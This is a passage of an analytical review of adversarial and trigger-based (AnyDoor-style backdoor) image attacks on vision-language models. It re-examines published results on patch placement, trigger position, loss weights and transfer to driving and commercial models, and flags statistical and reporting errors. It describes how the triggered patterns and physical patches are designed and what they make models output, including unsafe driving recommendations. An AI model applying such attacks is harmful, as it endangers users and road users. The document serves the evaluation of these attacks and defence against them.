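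In *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and Hu made patches for printing, which a camera may see from any angle. To account for this, their attack allows the patch to lie anywhere in the image and imitates movement with random rotations of up to 30 degrees, scale changes of up to 15% and small distortions. They also shape each patch to blend in with the picture around it, so it is probably not universal in the way AnyDoor's pattern is.

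They score answers by similarity to the target "I don't know" and by exact match. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5, with MS-COCO photographs in the first two rows:

| Attack | Similarity | Exact match | Similarity after random transformations | Exact match after random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyDoor | 0.734 | 71.4 | 0.675 | 61.6 |
| New patch | 0.890 | 87.5 | 0.847 | 82.5 |
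| New patch, printed and photographed | 0.805 | 75.7 | not reported | not reported |

Random transformations of the attacked image reduce AnyDoor's exact match by 9.8 points and the new patch's by 5.0. This fits the idea that training a patch at many positions and angles makes it less dependent on any one of them, though the two attacks differ in many other ways.

The 71.4 is weak evidence about AnyDoor's own results, because Liu, Chen and Hu changed the target and the pictures and give neither the placement nor the size of the AnyDoor pattern they used. The photographed result comes from 100 images, so its margin of error could be 8 points either way. Lighting and camera quality also differ from the digital test, so the drop from 87.5 to 75.7 can't be attributed to position alone.

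None of these studies reports scores by location. An evaluator could measure the effect by moving a finished patch to each point of a grid and scoring the same questions every time. If a patch scores 90 in its original place and 20 elsewhere, it depends on its position. A patch that scores between 80 and 90 everywhere would be easier to use on a camera or a wall, because its placement would matter little.

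### Position among several images

For models that take several pictures in one query, position also means which picture carries the perturbation. An attacker who places an advertisement on a web page doesn't know whether the model will read it first or last. The model links words such as "image 1" to the picture that follows them, and a perturbation that works in one position could fail in another. *LAMP* adds a term to the attack that is meant to weaken this link.

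The metric is ASR, defined as the share of wrong answers. The table shows it with and without the position term for Mantis-CLIP, the model used to make the patterns, under a limit of ε = 12/255:

| Benchmark | Questions | Without the position term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-Eval | 217 | 71.88 | 73.43 |
| NLVR2 | 6,967 | 50.47 | 52.73 |
| BLINK | 1,901 | 80.86 | 84.46 |
| Q-Bench | 1,000 | 68.64 | 71.42 |
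| MVBench | 4,000 | 75.55 | 77.67 |

The position-invariance term raises ASR on all five benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.6 points. The gain on Mantis-Eval is only three questions, so it could be due to chance. The gains on the larger benchmarks are less likely to be due to chance, but they are small. None of these gains shows that the attack is position-invariant, meaning that it scores the same in every slot, because average ASR can rise while the differences between slots stay the same.

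Random guessing would also give a high ASR on NLVR2. The model must judge whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true, so by guessing it would be wrong half the time, and an ASR of 52.73 is barely above that.

*LAMP* compares slots but describes the result without giving figures. ASR was highest with the first two pictures perturbed, a little lower with the last two, and lowest with the first and last, so it still depends somewhat on position. Four pictures can be paired in six ways, so a full test would need the other three pairs. It would also need the same comparison without the position term, to show whether the term reduces the differences between slots.

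One example in the paper illustrates what invariance would look like. The question asks which of two pictures shows a more developed place, and the attacked model picks the wrong one. When the pictures are swapped, the correct label changes from B to A and the model's answer changes from A to B, so it picks the same wrong picture both times.

### Where the trigger stands in the question

The trigger has a position too. The AnyDoor experiment that moved it from the start of the question to a random place, and so cost the attack most of its stealth on SVIT and DALL-E, also covered VQAv2:

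| Dataset | Trigger | Exact match | BLEU@4 without the trigger | ROUGE-L without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Start | 89.5 | 45.1 | 73.1 |
| VQAv2 | Random | 86.5 | 33.8 | 62.9 |
| SVIT | Start | 95.0 | 41.4 | 61.3 |
| SVIT | Random | 73.5 | 7.8 | 28.4 |
| DALL-E | Start | 95.5 | 46.6 | 76.0 |
| DALL-E | Random | 92.0 | 16.8 | 49.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that moving the perturbation does no harm, but they base this on exact match alone. That score falls by six answers out of 200 on VQAv2 and seven on DALL-E, which chance could easily explain. On SVIT it falls by 43 answers, too many to be chance, so the claim fails there even by the measure that favours it. Preservation drops on all three datasets, though least steeply on VQAv2.

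Scores on questions without the trigger also change with the trigger's position, probably because the two rows for each dataset come from different patterns. When Lu and colleagues tested a lowercase version of the trigger on the default pattern, the scores for untriggered questions stayed at exactly 45.1 and 73.1 on VQAv2, as they should if neither the pattern nor the questions had changed. With random placement these scores changed, so the researchers almost certainly made new patterns using triggers in varying places.

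If so, the experiment shows that an attacker can make a pattern for a movable trigger, and that such a pattern disturbs ordinary answers more. It doesn't show whether a pattern made for a trigger at the start also reacts to the word later in the question. Four combinations would settle both points:

| | Tested with the trigger at the start | Tested with the trigger at a random place |
|---|---|---|
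| Pattern made for the start | The default result | Not reported |
| Pattern made for random places | Not reported | The random-placement result |

The upper-right cell matters most to a defender. If the default pattern responds to the trigger anywhere, people who happen to use the word in the middle of a sentence will set it off. Such accidents will be rarer if it responds only at the start, and the attacker will lose little, since whoever speaks the trigger can choose to say it first.

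A model can more easily tell triggered questions from ordinary ones when the trigger is always the first word. With a movable trigger, the pattern has to make the model react to one word anywhere in the question and ignore every other word, so the model may mistake more ordinary questions for triggered ones. These false activations would lower BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L. By our arithmetic, the ROUGE-L scores on VQAv2 allow a false activation rate of at most 30% with a fixed trigger and 41% with a movable one, but heavier rewording of ordinary answers would explain the lower scores equally well.

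An average over random positions can also hide where the attack fails. The 73.5 on SVIT could mean that the trigger works about three times in four at any position, or that it nearly always works in the first three quarters of a question and hardly ever in the last. A table by position would show which, but with 200 questions split into four groups of 50, a success rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. An evaluator could compare positions more precisely with the same questions by asking each one four times, with the trigger in a different quarter each time, and comparing the results question by question.

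## Training images, loss weights and the model under attack

Lu and colleagues made most of AnyDoor's patterns from 40 image-question pairs, gave the attack's two aims equal weight and attacked the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They also varied each of these choices, using the six-pixel border unless stated otherwise.

### The number of training pairs

A training pair is a picture with a question, and it needs no human answer. With more pairs a pattern is less likely to overfit, so it should both deliver the target string and preserve ordinary answers better. Each cell gives exact match on triggered questions, then BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L on untriggered ones:

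| Training pairs | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 89.5 / 45.1 / 73.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 / 61.3 | 95.5 / 46.6 / 76.0 |
| 80 | 88.5 / 50.0 / 76.7 | 90.0 / 38.3 / 58.5 | 100.0 / 45.3 / 75.0 |
| 120 | 91.5 / 50.9 / 76.3 | 97.5 / 40.2 / 59.5 | 100.0 / 42.5 / 74.0 |
| 160 | 98.5 / 51.1 / 75.5 | 93.5 / 41.5 / 61.6 | 99.0 / 41.3 / 72.0 |
| 200 | 96.5 / 56.0 / 79.8 | 98.0 / 42.4 / 61.5 | 86.5 / 53.7 / 79.6 |

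On VQAv2, as expected, going from 40 to 200 pairs raises the scores. It adds 14 successes in 200, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.006, our arithmetic), and 10.9 points of BLEU@4. On SVIT, the scores move up and down without a clear trend.

On the DALL-E images, exact match reaches 100.0 with 80 and 120 pairs, then drops to 86.5 with 200. BLEU@4 falls slowly to 41.3, then jumps to 53.7 with 200 pairs. That last attack seems to have partly failed, leaving more of the ordinary answers unchanged. Lu and colleagues gave every pattern the same number of improvement steps, so the 200-pair pattern may have needed more. It may also just be an unlucky pattern.

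The largest SVIT set has the highest exact match and BLEU@4, although the paper's appendix incorrectly reports that intermediate sizes gave the best results for SVIT as well as DALL-E.

The two sets of patterns compared above for the effect of size also differ in training pairs, with one set made from 40 and the other from 80. By our count, doubling the pairs raised exact match in nine of the 18 settings, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in two. The average gain was 2.3 points, but it came entirely from the 32-pixel corner patches on VQAv2, where exact match rose from 3.0 to 50.5. The other 17 settings lost 0.4 points on average. The largest drop, from 96.0 to 70.0, was for 48-pixel patches on SVIT. The evidence for using more pairs therefore comes mainly from one border and one dataset.

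### Two aims and their weights

The search for a triggered pattern has to judge every candidate on both aims. It can do so with two penalties. A is high when the model is unlikely to produce the target string in response to a triggered question, and B is high when it is unlikely to repeat its clean answer to an ordinary one. The search tries to make a weighted sum small:

total = w₁ × A + w₂ × B

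Only the ratio of the weights affects which candidate is best, since doubling both doubles every total. In this invented example, three candidates compete:

| Candidate | A | B | Total, equal weights | Total, w₁ doubled | Total, w₂ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attack, poor disguise | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | **1.3** | 2.0 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.0** | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weak attack, good disguise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | **1.3** |

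Equal weights select the compromise. Doubling the target weight w₁ selects the strong attack, and doubling the preservation weight w₂ selects the good disguise.

If the search always found the best pattern, doubling w₁ could never make A worse. Let A and B be the penalties of the best pattern under equal weights, and A′ and B′ those of the best pattern after w₁ doubles. Each pattern is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

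A + B ≤ A′ + B′

2A′ + B′ ≤ 2A + B

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives A′ ≤ A. The same argument applies to w₂ and B.

A published score that moves the wrong way must therefore have another cause. The search may have stopped early, or the pattern may have overfitted, as with the dips at larger values of ε. The scores may also follow the penalties only loosely.

### Weight results that contradict the text

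Lu and colleagues tried four weightings. In the last row of the table, the two weights vary at random and always add up to one. Each cell gives exact match and BLEU@4:

| Weights | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 89.5 / 45.1 | 95.0 / 41.4 | 95.5 / 46.6 |
| Target weight doubled | 92.5 / 33.2 | 91.5 / 38.6 | 85.0 / 54.6 |
| Preservation weight doubled | 86.0 / 39.4 | 84.5 / 40.8 | 96.0 / 43.5 |
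| Random | 93.0 / 46.8 | 99.5 / 38.0 | 96.0 / 46.2 |

In discussing VQAv2, the paper claims that doubling the preservation weight improves the answers to untriggered questions. But BLEU@4 on VQAv2 was 39.4 with that weight doubled, compared with 45.1 with equal weights. Both BLEU@4 and ROUGE-L were lower than with equal weights on all three datasets. On VQAv2, the claim is true only in comparison with doubling the target weight, which gave a BLEU@4 of 33.2. On the DALL-E images, it is false even in that comparison.

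Doubling the target weight produced seven fewer successes on SVIT and 21 fewer on DALL-E, although it should have produced more. It produced six more on VQAv2, but that difference could easily be chance.

The DALL-E rows may be in the wrong order. If the two middle rows were swapped, doubling the target weight would give 96.0 and 43.5, and doubling the preservation weight would give 85.0 and 54.6, as the theory predicts. The appendix also reports more exact matches and more altered ordinary answers for DALL-E when the target weight rises. A labelling error would explain why the table disagrees with both the theory and the appendix, but only the original outputs could confirm it.

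Lu and colleagues conclude that random weights "significantly" improve every score and give an optimal balance. On VQAv2, random weights added seven successes (p ≈ 0.2) and 1.7 points of BLEU@4. On SVIT, they gave the highest exact match of the four rows, 199 of 200, but the lowest BLEU@4. On DALL-E, they differed from equal weights by one success and 0.4 points. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that random weights did no harm on VQAv2 and DALL-E.

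### Single patterns and choosing on the test questions

Each of these rows describes one pattern, and the paper doesn't directly estimate how much a second pattern made with the same weights would differ. The five SVIT patterns made from 40 to 200 pairs allow a rough estimate, because their scores show no clear trend. Their exact-match scores have a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If patterns made with identical settings vary as much, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so most of the changes in exact match on VQAv2 and SVIT in the weights table could be noise (our arithmetic). The 10-point losses, on SVIT with the preservation weight doubled and on DALL-E with the target weight doubled, are harder to explain as noise.

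This estimate can also be used to calculate the bias from reporting only the best setting. If five settings are equally good and the score of a single pattern varies by 3.3 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be almost 4 points above the settings' true level.

By our count, Lu and colleagues report scores on VQAv2 alone for 27 patterns aimed at the same model with the default trigger and target. They mention no separate set of questions for choosing among settings, and they say they chose equal weights "to achieve optimal performance on benign testing samples". This suggests, but does not prove, that test scores guided the choice.

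The bias matters most for claims about the best setting, such as the peak of 98.5 with 160 pairs, which is only four successes more than with 200. It matters less for AnyDoor's default results, because Lu and colleagues kept 40 pairs and equal weights as their defaults although other settings scored higher on VQAv2.

### LLaVA-1.5 with a larger language model

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has a larger version of the Vicuna language model. Lu and colleagues attacked both versions on VQAv2:

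| Pattern | Exact match, 7B | Exact match, 13B | BLEU@4, 7B | BLEU@4, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, ε = 48/255 | 56.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Corner patches, 48 pixels | 87.5 | 86.5 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 89.5 | 89.5 | 45.1 | 36.0 |

They conclude that the smaller model is more vulnerable. Only the whole-image pattern supports this, with 23 fewer successes on the larger model (p ≈ 0.02). The models differ by two successes with the patches and by none with the borders. With the border, the larger model's ordinary answers also changed more than the smaller model's, by nine points of BLEU@4. That comparison is rough because BLEU@4 also depends on the length of each model's answers.

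With one pattern per cell, the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from chance variation in the search. The paper doesn't specify whether the 13B model was tested on new patterns or on those made for the 7B model. If the patterns were new, the experiment doesn't test whether a pattern made for one model works on another.

### Transfer between open models

An attacker who can't inspect the target model can make a pattern using a different model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer, but they measure it in such different ways that their percentages can't be ranked against each other.

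Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three VLMs that recommend driving actions. In a simulator, they put a patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk and made one patch for each model. Their ASR is the share of video frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action the attacker wants, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian:

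| Patch made for | ASR on Dolphins | ASR on OmniDrive | ASR on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

Patches lost some of their effect on other models in five of the six cases, but still succeeded in 58% to 72% of frames. The paper's headline figure, "transfer rates" of 73% to 91%, is something else:

transfer rate = ASR on the new model / ASR on the model the patch was made for

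A patch that succeeds in 10% of frames on every model has a perfect transfer rate of 1.

One entry also doesn't follow the formula. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, 72.1/71.7 is 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which is 72.1 divided by OmniDrive's 84.4. The highway results contain the same error. Correcting the crosswalk entry raises OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate there from 0.81 to 0.89, making it the most exposed of the three models. Fernandez and colleagues had ranked Dolphins first and described OmniDrive as partly isolated by its different vision encoder. In plain ASR, transferred patches averaged 63.5% on Dolphins, 65.2% on OmniDrive and 65.3% on LeapVAD (our arithmetic), differences too small to distinguish the models with five simulated drives per cell.

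The results tables also omit how often each model made the unsafe recommendation without a patch, although Fernandez and colleagues recorded drives without one. Some of the 58% to 72% may therefore be errors the models would have made anyway.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) combined a universal image pattern with a change to the question, and measured how close the answer's meaning came to "I am sorry". An attack made for LLaVA reached a similarity of 0.883 on LLaVA and 0.853 on MiniGPT-4, compared with 0.36 and 0.41 for answers to clean inputs.

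In the table behind these figures, moving from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 lowers the score by exactly 0.030 on classification, captioning, both kinds of VQA and the overall average. Elsewhere, moving an attack from MS-COCO pictures to DALL-E pictures lowers all four task scores by exactly 0.045. Separate measurements would almost never differ by a constant to three decimal places, and the paper doesn't explain why these do. Until somebody can check the raw answers, these scores are weak evidence of transfer.

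Two other 2026 studies report strong transfer but give little information about VQA. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), combines one image pattern with a one-word replacement in the text. It covers image-caption matching, captioning, and locating the object that a phrase describes. The abstract of *MADA-Attack* (2026) gives an average ASR of 82.60% for classification and 73.42% for captioning. For VQA it gives only a 10% improvement over the best earlier method, without specifying whether this is relative or in percentage points.

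Researchers who propose a new attack have a reason to stress how poorly earlier methods transfer, but the complaint is common. Ye, Li and colleagues write in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* that existing universal perturbations often transfer poorly to other models, especially when the attacker can't access their internals.

### Commercial models

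The *VisInject* study tested a commercial model only once, with an uploaded screenshot, and the attack failed. Other groups have tested commercial models more extensively. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from AnyDoor's, made one pattern per target picture in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. Adding the pattern to any photograph is meant to make the model describe the target, such as a cat. Fang, Fang and Wang also tried their attack on commercial models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, but they made a separate perturbation for each picture.

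| Study | One perturbation serves | Models | Success means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | Many pictures | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 | The answer matches the target picture | 23.7 and 19.9 points above the best earlier universal method |
| Fang, Fang and Wang | Many pictures and questions | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | Not defined for this test | ASR of 37.9%, 41.3% and 49.6% |
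| Nie and colleagues | One picture, with several questions and models | GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 | The answer matches the target picture | ASR of 77.2%, 81.6% and 80.9% |

The gains in the top row were measured on photographs that were not used to make the pattern, which is the right test of universality. The gains alone don't give the attack's success rate, since an improvement of 23.7 points could raise it from 10% to 33.7% or from 60% to 83.7%, with very different consequences for a user. A language-model judge or a keyword search decides whether the answer matches, so its errors also affect the figure.

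The middle row has another problem besides the regular differences in the same paper's other tables. Fang, Fang and Wang change the question by altering the numbers that represent its words inside the model. GPT-4o users can send text and pictures but can't edit those numbers, and the researchers don't explain what they sent instead. They also give the limit on the image pattern as 8/255 in one passage and 16/255 in another.

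The high rates in the bottom row are for perturbations made for one photograph each, so they are not direct evidence about universal perturbations. Such a perturbation can exploit what is in its photograph, which a universal one can't. The gap between the rates for the two kinds on GPT-5.4 could be small or very large.

Promptfoo's attack catalogue has an entry, *Universal MLLM Target Matching*, that lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models Lu, Yu and colleagues evaluated. Another entry describes a universal pattern that caused misreadings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither entry can replace scores on a stated set of questions.

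None of these studies reports a universal perturbation on GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 or anything newer. None reports VQA accuracy on a commercial model before and after a universal attack, or tries a triggered attack like AnyDoor's on one. Success with a target picture is weak evidence that a triggered attack would work. Lu, Yu and colleagues push the model's reading of the image towards another image, whatever the question is. A triggered pattern also has to make the answer depend on one word of the question, which probably ties it more closely to the language model it was made for. An evaluator could test a triggered attack on a commercial model with the same four combinations of picture and question used to detect false activation.
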